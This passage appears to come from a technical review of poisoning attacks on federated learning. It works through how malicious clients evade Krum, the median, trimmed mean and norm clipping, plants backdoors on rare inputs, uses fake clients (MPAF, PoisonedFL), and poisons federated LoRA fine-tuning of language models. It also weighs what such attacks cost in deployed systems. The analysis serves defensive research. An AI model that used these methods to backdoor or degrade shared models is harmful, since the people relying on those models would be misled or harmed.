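Under norm clipping, a model-poisoning attacker can still choose the direction of its update and send the same update in every round. Most attacks since 2019 do one or both, and many also get past Krum and the median.

### Krum and the median without large factors

The 2018 experiments had already shown that attacks on some aggregation rules don't require a large boosting factor. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a group of ten clients whose server used Krum, which applies only the most central update. They used a boosting factor of λ = 2, compared with 10 against averaging, and disguised the update by alternating minimisation. Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. The model learned the wrong label for the sandal and still converged to good accuracy.

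Such a low factor is enough because Krum picks one update instead of averaging them, so other clients' updates don't dilute the attacker's. With η = 1, if Krum picks the attacker's unboosted update, the global model becomes the attacker's own model.

That proved easy. The undisguised attack, which trains only on the mislabelled sandal, did even better, and Krum picked it in 34 of 40 rounds. But the model's overall accuracy collapsed, because in those rounds the server applied an update that hadn't been trained on ordinary data.

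Krum probably chose this odd update because it was small. Honest updates have a common part, which everyone's data support, and a part that differs by chance. In a model with many parameters, the chance parts of two clients' updates are usually almost at right angles. If the common part has length 1 and each chance part has length 3, two honest updates are √(9 + 9) ≈ 4.2 apart, but an update of all zeros is only √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 from each of them. Whenever the chance part is longer than the common part, an update near zero is usually closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the true gradient is long compared with the chance variation.

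Bhagoji and colleagues needed no boosting against the coordinate-wise median, and the model kept good accuracy because the median uses values from all the clients. One attacker among ten can only move each median from one middle value towards the next, but it can do this for every parameter at once and choose each move to favour the wrong label. Alternating minimisation failed here, perhaps because so much ordinary training left too little of the malicious change in the update.

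### Pointing against the honest mean

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) identified a gap in the guarantees for these rules. The guarantees limit the distance between the server's result and the honest mean, but for the loss to fall, the result also has to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. This is measured by the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in two vectors and is negative if the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart.

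Limiting how far the result can be from the honest mean guarantees the right direction only while that mean is larger than the limit. Suppose an aggregation rule guarantees a result within 0.2 of the honest mean. If the mean is +1.0, the result is at least +0.8. Near the end of training, when the mean has shrunk to +0.1, the result can be −0.1, which makes the model worse.

In their example for the median, three honest clients send −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, which average +0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest average. The attackers don't need such large numbers. If both sent −0.2, the median would still be −0.1, and a length limit of 0.3 would not change any of the five values.

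The paper proves a version of this for when attackers make up just under half of the clients. The attackers can reverse the median's expected direction if the true gradient of every parameter is smaller than σ/√(h − 1), where h is the number of honest clients and σ is the standard deviation of their values. With 13 honest clients and 12 attackers, the gradient has to be smaller than about 0.29σ. This condition is more likely to hold as training goes on and the gradient shrinks.

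To get past Krum, attackers must send small values. Suppose six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum is supposed to tolerate three bad clients in nine, and each score uses the four nearest updates. For an attacker, these are the other two attackers' updates and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so the server applies −0.1. If the attackers had sent −1.0, their score would have been about 2.04 and Krum would have picked the honest 0.14.

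The CIFAR-10 experiments followed the same pattern. There were 25 clients, and each attacker sent the mean of the honest clients' updates multiplied by −ε. With 12 attackers, the median failed at both ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and training stalled even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed at small values of ε and at ε = 1, but not at ε = 10.

Earlier tests had missed these failures. Blanchard and colleagues tried a reversed vector on Krum, but made it very long. Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta think probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones. An attacker that controls the update can put all of its values on the harmful side. This advantage over data poisoning does not depend on the update's size, so clipping does not remove it.

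However, the attackers in these tests made up nearly half of all clients and knew the exact mean of the honest clients' updates. Few real attackers would have either advantage.

### Shifts hidden among honest updates

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch and colleagues, 2019) hides the attack within the ordinary differences between clients. For each parameter, the attacker takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values and sends μ + zσ. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested the attack with z = 0.74. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 23% of honest clients send a higher value for each parameter, so the attacker's value looks ordinary.

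The malicious update as a whole also looks normal. If all d parameters have the same standard deviation σ, a typical honest update is σ√d from the mean, while the malicious one is 0.74σ√d from it. The malicious update is about 1.24σ√d from each honest update, while two honest updates are about 1.41σ√d apart, so Krum will tend to rate the malicious update as more central than the honest ones.

The shift can still do damage because all the attackers make it together. If 20 of 100 clients send this update, the average of every parameter moves by about 0.15σ. The mean of the other 80 has a chance error of only about 0.11σ, upward for some parameters and downward for others.

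Other attacks choose the shift by optimisation. Fang and colleagues (2020) looked for the update that moves the server's result furthest from what it would have been without the attack, using different versions for different aggregation rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed two attacks that don't require the attacker to know the rule. In Min-Max, the malicious update can be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead limits the sum of the malicious update's distances to the honest updates.

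In all of these attacks, malicious updates can deviate further without standing out when honest clients' updates differ more from one another. Xie, Fang and Gong found that the attacks were less effective against defences when clients' data were similar. The attacker also has to know or estimate the honest updates, which usually means compromising many real clients.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

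A backdoor is harder to plant, because the update has to change particular outputs without changing the rest. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, made this easier by choosing inputs that rarely occur in anyone's data. They labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

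An attacker can use projected gradient descent to stay within the size limit. The attacker picks a maximum distance δ from the global model and trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. Whenever training takes the model further than δ away, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point within that distance and continues. This lets the attacker search for the best backdoor that fits the limit. An attacker who only shortens the finished update may lose part of the change that makes the backdoor work.

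A rare input needs a smaller change because it activates the network differently from ordinary inputs. Suppose a layer of the network represents every ordinary input as (1, 0) and the backdoor input as (1, a). The attacker wants to raise the wrong label's score by 1 for the backdoor input without affecting ordinary inputs. The first weight can't change, so the second must change by 1/a. If a = 0.1, the layer represents the two inputs almost identically, and the change has length 10. If a = 2, the change has length 0.5.

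Wang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the change must be larger when backdoor inputs are closer to ordinary ones. Their proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, but real training sets usually have far more examples than a layer has units. The result helps explain the effect, but it can't be used to predict how large an update a real backdoor will need.

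Rare inputs also help the backdoor last, as Lycklama and colleagues later found in their clipping tests. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, the attack weakened but was still fairly strong. It weakened further when honest clients had 90% of them.

The main tests covered images and tweets, with an attacker taking part in one of every ten rounds. The projected attack, with its distance limit tuned to the defence, got past norm clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum (which averages several central updates) and a geometric median (which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Krum strengthened the attack when it picked the malicious update and ignored the honest ones.

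Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled only the data. On images, ordinary training on the poisoned data still got past clipping and the geometric median, probably because the attacker could plant the backdoor a little at a time. It had trouble with Krum and Multi-Krum because the poisoned data usually produced long updates. On tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not Krum. Poisoned data could therefore get these rare backdoors past a length limit, but getting past rules that compare updates generally required control of the update.

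Rules that reject unusual updates also exclude honest clients with unusual data. In one test, ten honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never picked an update from any of them. In another, an honest client had 588 pictures of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it rejected this client too, and the model did badly on the WOW planes.

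Inspecting the finished model instead is difficult. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network matches a correct labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. This worst-case result doesn't rule out finding particular backdoors. But ordinary test data is unlikely to include a rare trigger, so good test results are only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

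### Small pushes that add up

Damage can also build up over many rounds, even with a limit on each round. Suppose the server averages updates from 100 clients per round with τ = 3 and η = 1, and one of the clients is an attacker. The attacker can move the model by at most 3/100 = 0.03 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, contributions of this size in the same direction total 30. If each contribution has a random sign, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.03 × √1,000 ≈ 0.95.

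Honest training also undoes some of the attacker's change, as in the earlier model of repeated data poisoning. If it removes 1% of the accumulated change in each round, the total levels off at about 3 instead of reaching 30. The attacker therefore does best with a direction that honest clients don't correct, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger. For an untargeted attack, a random direction may work, because small random changes to a large network often have little effect on its accuracy at first, which leaves honest training little to correct.

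*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) applies this idea with fake clients that have no training data. An attacker can create them by running many copies of a phone's software on one computer and enrolling each copy as a client. The attacker chooses a bad model w', such as one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends λ(w' − w), where w is the current global model. The attack needs only w, which the server sends to every selected client. The main tests used a λ of one million, but once a defence has removed the size, the attack depends on the updates still pointing towards the same bad model.

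They used 1,000 honest clients and, by default, 100 fake ones, all of which took part in every round. With plain averaging, only 1% fake clients reduced the global model's accuracy to that of random guessing. They then tested the trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, with k equal to the number of fake clients. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points with 10% fake clients and by 49 with 25%. Sending random noise, or the reverse of the last change in the global model, lowered accuracy by at most 4 points with 10% fake clients.

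The trimmed mean discards the fake clients' extreme values, but they still bias the result. In the earlier example, nine honest clients send −0.3, −0.2 and so on up to +0.5, and an attacker sends −10.9. With k = 1, the server drops −10.9 and +0.5, and the remaining eight values average +0.05 instead of the honest clients' average of +0.1. The bias is small, but the attacker can apply it in the same direction in every round.

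Adding norm clipping didn't fix this. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 85% without an attack or clipping. With 10% fake clients and both defences, the best accuracy at any clipping limit was 68%. Lower limits weakened the attack, but they also shortened honest updates and made the model less accurate even when there was no attack.

Xie, Fang and Gong argue that even MPAF loses much of its effect because its updates partly cancel each other out. MPAF pushes the model toward a fixed target, but the direction to that target changes as the model changes. In one test, more than 35% of the parameters in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next. For the attack by Fang and colleagues, the share was about 10% in the first 1,000 rounds, when the attack did a lot of damage, and rose above 40% later, when the model recovered.

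Their own attack, PoisonedFL, removes the sign changes. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and all the fake clients keep to that choice throughout training. Only the sizes of the changes vary. The attacker estimates the sizes of honest changes from the global model's last movement and imitates them. It also checks how many parameters have moved in their chosen directions. If the number is no higher than chance could easily explain, the server has probably filtered out the updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

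The tests had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, of which the server picked a tenth per round. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90%, the final models had these errors:

| Defence | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 35% | 35% | 44% | 45% | 35% | 90% |
| Median | 34% | 34% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 90% |
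| Trimmed mean | 35% | 35% | 50% | 49% | 68% | 90% |
| Norm clipping | 35% | 36% | 58% | 63% | 90% | 90% |
| FLTrust | 35% | 34% | 33% | 34% | 34% | 89% |
| FLAME | 38% | 35% | 38% | 37% | 37% | 80% |
| FLCert | 38% | 40% | 38% | 38% | 62% | 90% |
| FLDetector | 34% | 38% | 34% | 90% | 34% | 90% |

FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. FLAME groups clients' models by direction and rejects suspicious groups. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, but PoisonedFL's updates are consistent. Min-Max, *A Little Is Enough* and the attacks by Fang and colleagues had access to all the honest updates in these tests, while MPAF and PoisonedFL did not.

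A rough calculation shows why norm clipping fails here. On average, each round has 120 honest clients and 24 fake ones, and the server sets the limit τ to the average length of an honest update. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel. If they all pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be about √120 × τ ≈ 11τ long. The 24 fake updates all point the same way, so their sum can be 24τ long.

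The version of *A Little Is Enough* tested here probably did little because its added shift of 0.74σ was too small. The shift is always upwards, so sign changes between rounds don't explain this attack's result in the table.

Across five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error under every defence, by between 16 and 88 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The authors tried to detect the attack by looking for clients whose signs never change, but this check could be evaded by reversing a small share of the signs at random. The attack depends on a system that lets outsiders enrol clients, and the authors acknowledge that it would be much harder among verified organisations such as banks and hospitals.

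PoisonedFL relies more completely on control of the update than a boosted backdoor does. Its direction is random and doesn't come from any training examples. A client that trained honestly on poisoned data would have trouble keeping to that direction, because its gradients change as the global model changes. But the attack can only ruin the model, since a backdoor needs a particular direction.

### Two tests from 2026

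Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, repeated some of these comparisons and got very different results. They measured the loss of accuracy with 20% malicious clients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, PoisonedFL did the following damage in the two papers:

| Defence | Xie, Fang and Gong | Mouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 73 points | 5 points |
| Median | 82 points | 8 points |
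| Trimmed mean | 87 points | 14 points |
| FLTrust | 85 points | 7 points |
| FLAME | 86 points | 4 points |

The setting probably explains part of the gap. Xie, Fang and Gong simulated a large system with differing data and trained the digit model for 6,000 rounds. Mouri and colleagues mostly simulated small groups of organisations with similar data, and one of their tests lasted only 250 rounds, which would leave much less time for an attack that works by accumulation. But the attack was also fairly weak in their simulation of 50,000 clients with 500 per round, where it reduced accuracy by between 2 and 22 points under the various defences. Each paper reports that its own attack is the strongest overall, so a test by a third group would be useful.

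Mouri and colleagues propose an attack that needs no communication between compromised clients. Each client trains honestly and then shifts the result in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the global model has changed in past rounds, so that the update stays within the normal range. On MNIST, the stronger version lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but by about 80 under FLAME and three other, more elaborate defences. Newer defences were not reliably better than the simple rules from 2017 and 2018.

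FLTrust held up best. Across eight tests, it limited the loss from this attack to between 1.8 and 8.8 points, and no other attack in the comparison caused a loss of more than about 12. It has an advantage over the other defences because its reference comes from the server's own data, so attackers can't shift that reference by sending similar updates. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping such data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. That objection is weaker if the operator can collect a few hundred examples without taking them from clients. A greater difficulty is that a small clean dataset may not resemble the clients' data.

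*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few clients known to be honest as the reference instead of clean data. The server projects the updates onto the two directions in which they differ most, then groups the ones that lie close together. This is a promising way to find attacks that stay within the normal variation among honest updates, because a shift that is tiny in each parameter can be obvious along a direction that combines them. The method then tries to recover honest updates that look like outliers, so that clients with unusual data can still contribute.

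Zhang and colleagues report that the defence outperforms earlier ones on two image datasets and a dataset of news articles, including when attackers behave honestly in some rounds. The server has to know at least two honest clients in advance. A group of hospitals could probably meet that condition, but it would be difficult for a phone system that doesn't track its clients' identities.

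## From 2021: how much damage is possible in deployed systems

Most attacks that get past clipping or the median need a large share of clients. PoisonedFL used a sixth, and some of the 2019 attacks on the median used nearly half. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could control close to that share of a large deployed system. By their account, leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and defence papers up to 50%. The keyboard app Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

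The paper concludes that production systems are highly robust to untargeted poisoning, in some cases even with plain averaging. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they knew deployed systems well but also had a stake in the answer.

### What an attacker can afford

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, but would then have to break into the software on every one. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked devices or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker must also hide from Android's malware checks and employ engineers to keep up with changes to the training code. A criminal with that much access to people's phones could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. Anyone who reached 10% of the clients would probably be an insider at the app's developer and could attack the server directly.

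They therefore treat 0.01% of clients as the practical maximum for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. These limits are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among experts. The attack paper *BadSampler* (2024) accepts the criticism of earlier work and keeps its tests within the 2021 ranges.

Attackers pay for each phone, so the cost of controlling a given percentage depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, controlling 0.01% of a billion phones takes 100,000 phones and costs $2.5 million. In a system with 10,000 phones, $2,500 buys 100 phones, which is 1%. The percentage limits are therefore much less convincing for small systems, yet Shejwalkar and colleagues apply them to cross-device systems with as few as a thousand clients.

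### Two realistic attackers

They sort untargeted attackers by whether they control data or updates, whether they can see the global model, and whether they act once or repeatedly. Of the eight combinations, they consider two realistic. One attacker poisons the data once, before training, and never sees the model. The other controls the updates, sees the model whenever the server selects a compromised client, and adapts each time. They reason that anyone who can see the model during training has already broken into the phone and can choose the update directly, while an attacker who can't see the model has no information to use in adapting the attack.

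The data attack flips labels, either by a fixed rule or by giving each example the label to which the attacker's own model assigns the lowest probability. The attacker also creates many more examples by adding random noise to existing ones. In the FEMNIST test (handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes), an honest client has about 20 examples and makes five passes in batches of ten, so it takes 10 training steps. An attacker with 20,000 examples takes 10,000 steps, so its update can grow much larger without any boosting.

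The paper's update attack, projected gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on ordinary data and then scales the update to get past the server's aggregation rule. Under norm clipping, the attacker scales the update so that its norm equals the limit τ. Plain averaging has no limit, so the attacker multiplies the update by a factor such as 10^20.

### The results

The highest accuracy that each model reached under plain averaging was:

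| Dataset | Clients in total, and per round | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% poison updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000, 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000, 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000, 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On all three datasets, attackers who controlled updates did more damage than ten times as many attackers who controlled only data. The FEMNIST figures, which come from the paper's introduction, are doubtful because the results section reverses the order, giving a loss of about 2 points for poisoned updates and 5 for poisoned data.

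The 0.01% figure is also too small to be a fixed group of compromised clients. It comes to a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10, which had 1,000 clients, and half a client on Purchase. Each selected client may instead have had a small chance of being malicious.

Robust aggregation rules nearly eliminated the losses. With 1% of clients compromised, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point under norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under norm clipping.

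Shejwalkar and colleagues favour clipping because it takes little computation. It measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 12.5 million comparisons for 5,000 clients. Clipping also did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 when there was no attack, whereas the original Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy.

### How this fits with the 2017 proof

The 2017 proof showed that one client in a round can set the average to anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues say their results contradict the common belief that a single compromised client stops plain averaging from converging. The proof still holds, but it does not address how often such a client takes part.

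In the FEMNIST setup, each round has 50 clients, and each has a 0.01% chance of being compromised. That gives an average of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 compromised clients per round, or about one every 200 rounds. The chance that at least one takes part during the 500 rounds of training is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that a single selected attacker "prevents any further learning" under plain averaging, so one round is enough. Even after the server divides the update by 50, some parameters could be around 10^18. Honest clients can repair moderate damage, but they can't repair this, because computers usually store parameters to about seven significant digits and adding an honest client's change of 0.1 to a number that large leaves it unchanged.

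The table can still show 73.4% because it reports the highest accuracy in any round, including the rounds before the attack. The last column therefore mostly measures how far training got before the first malicious update arrived. If each round has a 0.5% chance of including a malicious update, half of all runs would receive one by round 139. The final model's accuracy would usually be far lower.

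Highest accuracy is still a reasonable measure if the operator tests every version and can go back to a good one. The operator then loses some rounds of training, but users never receive the broken model. Testing works less well against an attacker who boosts just enough to lower accuracy by a few points, because the operator may not notice the drop.

Honest training can undo damage of that size. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining damage, about a tenth of the original is left after 22 rounds, and the next attack comes after about 200. The final model suffers badly only if an attack happens in roughly the last 22 rounds, and the probability of that is about 10%. Cao and Gong object to calling this robust, because security is about the worst case and an attacker selected near the end can still ruin the model. I think their objection is right for plain averaging, where the operator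 would be relying on chance to keep attackers out of the last rounds.

Sampling also gives less protection as rounds get larger. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google trains Gboard models with 6,500 phones per round. If 0.01% of phones were compromised, about 48% of rounds would include at least one. With plain averaging, attackers would ruin such a model almost immediately, so a large system needs a limit on update size.

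Clipping changes the arithmetic completely. If a fraction m of clients is compromised, an average round includes mK of them, and each can move the model by at most ητ/K. Together they can move it by mητ per round, and over R rounds by

R m η τ.

The number of clients per round cancels out. With η = 1, attackers who control 0.01% of clients for 3,000 rounds can contribute at most 0.3τ in total, less than one update of the maximum length. In PoisonedFL's digit test, a sixth of the clients attacked for 6,000 rounds, so they could contribute up to 1,000τ. This difference largely explains why one group found clipping sufficient and the other found it useless.

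### Limits on data, and systems of organisations

Limiting how much data each client can use proved effective against data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to use a dataset at most 100 times the average size, because phones have little time to train in each round. At that size, they report negligible losses even with 10% of clients compromised. In the FEMNIST example, the limit cuts the attacker from 10,000 training steps to about 1,000.

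The phone's own software can enforce this limit against a data-poisoning attacker, who hasn't broken into that software, but not against an attacker who controls the update.

Other tests also found data poisoning weak when the aim is to lower accuracy. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports a negligible effect with up to 5% of clients poisoned. Even at 40%, the effect was minor when each of those clients had poisoned only a quarter of its examples.

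Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a cross-silo system of 50 organisations, each pooling data from many people, some of whom supplied poisoned examples. The attack had no effect under plain averaging, whether those people were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they consider such a break-in unlikely. This judgement about motives and security may be wrong for a particular group. A dishonest member does not need to break in. They also suggest elsewhere that a company might poison a competitor's model to gain an advantage. Every organisation normally takes part in every round, so sampling offers no protection if one attacks.

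### Cheap fake clients

Cao and Gong replied in 2022 with MPAF, an attack that uses cheap fake clients instead of compromised phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already excluded this case. In their view, a company that lets an attacker operate millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the costs of compromised and fake clients. They assume that a hacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 runs the target app. An attacker therefore has to buy 100 devices, for $100, to get one compromised client with real data, while a fake client costs $1.

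They also tested a mixture. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like. On CIFAR-10, with malicious clients making up 20% of the total and the server using the median, the results were:

| Attack | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake clients | $251 | 32.8% |
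| 1 compromised and 249 fake clients | $250 | 13.3% |
| 200 compromised clients | $20,000 | 10.6% |

An attacker with one real client's data could therefore do almost as much damage as an attacker with 200 real clients. Norm clipping was a more effective defense, though in a test where only 10% of clients were malicious. With the norm limit set to 0.5, accuracy was 52.5% under attack from fake clients and 41.7% under attack from compromised ones.

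The two sides disagree less than it seems. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers can't inject fake clients into Gboard or Siri on a large scale. They are concerned with apps built on third-party software, and with networks of cameras or routers. They leave plain averaging out of their tests because, they say, a single malicious client can reduce the model to random guessing. The 2021 paper, which Houmansadr also co-wrote, called that belief incorrect for large production systems.

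### Backdoors and average accuracy

The 2021 results cover only untargeted attacks. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor doesn't need to control a majority of clients, and under plain averaging needs to take part in only one round late in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that even simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

Clipping prevents a single phone from replacing the model, but it may not stop a backdoor from building up over many rounds. The 2018 backdoor about pasta from Astoria needed a change of length about 0.67. With a limit of 15, used in one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers controlling 0.01% of clients can contribute 0.0015 per round. They would need about 450 rounds if honest training undid none of their progress. If it undid more than about 0.2% of that progress each round, the change would never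 reach the needed length. The outcome depends on how fast other people's typing erases the backdoor, which could be very slow for a phrase that hardly anyone types.

Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal such an attack because, as with label flipping, an average can hide damage to a whole class. If the 100 classes in Purchase were equally common, a model that failed on every example of one class would lose only a point of accuracy. A loss of "less than one point" therefore suggests little harm to the average user, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to some users.

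### What operators do

Google's published accounts describe systems with more protection than plain averaging. Daly and colleagues report that Google launched more than 30 Gboard language models with differential privacy, which requires clipping, at ε values from 0.994 to 13.69. Apart from a tiny additional allowance, one phone can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most about 2.7 at the lowest ε and nearly 900,000 at the highest, where the formal guarantee puts almost no limit on poisoning.

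Where the clipping happens also matters. Daly and colleagues describe it as a local operation, and Google has used secure aggregation for Gboard language models. A compromised phone could skip the clipping and send a boosted update unless something else, such as the length proofs described earlier, prevents it. A system that uses differential privacy may therefore still be vulnerable to boosting.

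Google's older system also let each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. For one English model, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* gives a maximum of 8 contributions per phone in 5,000 rounds. This limit would rule out attacks that need the same phone in every round, unless a compromised phone can ignore the waiting period.

Google already uses the newer system for Gboard. Phones upload examples, and sealed hardware computes the gradients from them, so a compromised phone can poison its data but can't send a boosted update. The paper presents the design as an advance in privacy and doesn't discuss this benefit.

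The new design gives a data-poisoning attacker one advantage, because a poisoned upload is certain to be used in training. In the older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model, while in the newer one all 17.8 million uploads were used. A poisoned upload still has little influence, because each upload takes part in only one or two of 3,000 rounds, alongside about 6,500 others.

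Intel's OpenFL instead uses sealed hardware on the clients so that the server can check what code they ran. Both designs depend on hardware whose current versions have known security weaknesses.

The attacks described so far all took place in simulations, and none of these papers documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no real attack has happened, since an operator who can't see individual updates might not notice a small loss of accuracy or a rare backdoor.

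### Fine-tuning language models

Federated training of large language models is a newer target. Phones mostly can't train these models yet. Daly and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 20 million parameters, and said in 2024 that models with billions were out of reach. The likelier users are organisations that fine-tune an existing model together. They have few clients, all of which take part in every round, so they lack the protection that sampling gives a large phone system.

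To save computation, clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original model's weights and train two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to those weights. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on systems such as FedIT, where clients submit A and B separately. The server can inspect each matrix but never checks the product that changes the model. The attack constructs two matrices that look harmless separately but have a harmful product.

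Multiplying the matrices A and B also complicates limits on their size. If an attacker doubles both, their product becomes four times as large, so a server that allows each matrix twice its normal length allows a fourfold boost.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2, and reported that standard anomaly detectors missed it. The attacker needed neither training data nor contact with other clients. The attack is model poisoning, but it depends more on how the two matrices combine than on a large boosting factor.

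*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) likewise finds that federated language models are highly vulnerable to malicious clients and that the usual statistical defences fail with LoRA. It proposes a classifier trained to distinguish malicious LoRA updates from honest ones. The classifier doesn't transfer well between different base models, and it may become less reliable as honest updates change during training.

Poisoned data may also be more effective in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that fine-tuning usually makes only a small number of updates to the pre-trained model, so toxic examples can have a significant effect. A short training run also gives honest clients less time to undo the damage.

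Published tests of a plain boosted update in this setting are hard to find. The 2018 formula should still apply wherever a server averages whole updates without limiting their size. If the server averages A and B separately, the attacker has to boost both, and it is unclear how well a backdoor survives that.

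## From 2022: whether poisoned data can do the same harm

Experiments compare only known attacks, so a better choice of poisoned data might close the gaps measured so far between data poisoning and model poisoning. A proof can cover every possible dataset and update. Kairouz and colleagues conjectured in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that model poisoning is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal result. Several have appeared since 2022, and their conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker and concern different kinds of harm.

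### A dataset to match each converging attack

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, an attacker that can bring the global model to some target by choosing its updates can get as close as it likes to the same target by choosing only its data.

Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each client i keeps a local model θ_i of its own. Training fits each local model to its client's data and penalises its distance from the shared global model w. In one common version, training minimises

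Σ (loss of θ_i on client i's data) + β Σ ‖w − θ_i‖²,

where β sets how closely the local models must agree with w. In each round, client i sends the gradient of its own penalty, 2β(w − θ_i), and the server moves w against the sum of these gradients.

Training settles when the gradients cancel, which happens when w is the average of the local models. Suppose the nine honest clients in the running example have so much data that their local models stay at +0.1. To bring w to −1.0, the attacker needs a local model of −10.9, because (9 × 0.1 − 10.9)/10 = −1.0. The same number appears in the 2017 proof, but as an update that no honest training would produce. Here it is a local model, which a client can reach by training on poisoned data.

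The proof uses this fixed malicious model and has two steps. In the first, the attacker's updates settle at a final vector g while the global model settles at w. The attacker could instead have kept one local model, θ = w − g/(2β), throughout training and sent its gradients. At w, that model produces g, so the gradients still cancel. With β = 1/2, each honest client in the example sends −1.1 when w = −1.0, for a total of −9.9. The attacker must send g = +9.9, which gives θ = −1.0 − 9.9 = −10.9.

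In the second step, the attacker makes a dataset that trains its client to produce this model. The attacker collects many inputs and labels each one as the malicious model would. Suppose each example is a number x that adds ½(θ − x)² to the loss, and every x is −10.9. With w held at −1.0, nine examples give a local model of about −9.9, because the penalty still pulls the model towards w. With 99 examples, it reaches −10.8.

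### What the equivalence requires

The losses must be convex, which roughly means that they have no separate valleys, so the final model doesn't depend on the path training takes. An attacker who chooses updates can also influence the path, which in a neural network can determine which of many low-loss models training produces.

A client with enough data must also be able to recover its preferred model, whatever data the other clients hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC* learning and prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. Deep neural networks generally lack it because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function they compute, so there is no single set of parameters to recover. The theory can still apply when clients train only the last layer of an otherwise fixed network, if the attacker can construct inputs that produce whatever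 values it wants at that layer.

This recovery depends on summing the loss over a client's examples, so that more examples have more influence on the local model. If training used the average loss instead, the local model in the example would stay at about −6 no matter how many copies of −10.9 the attacker supplied, and the attacker would need more extreme examples.

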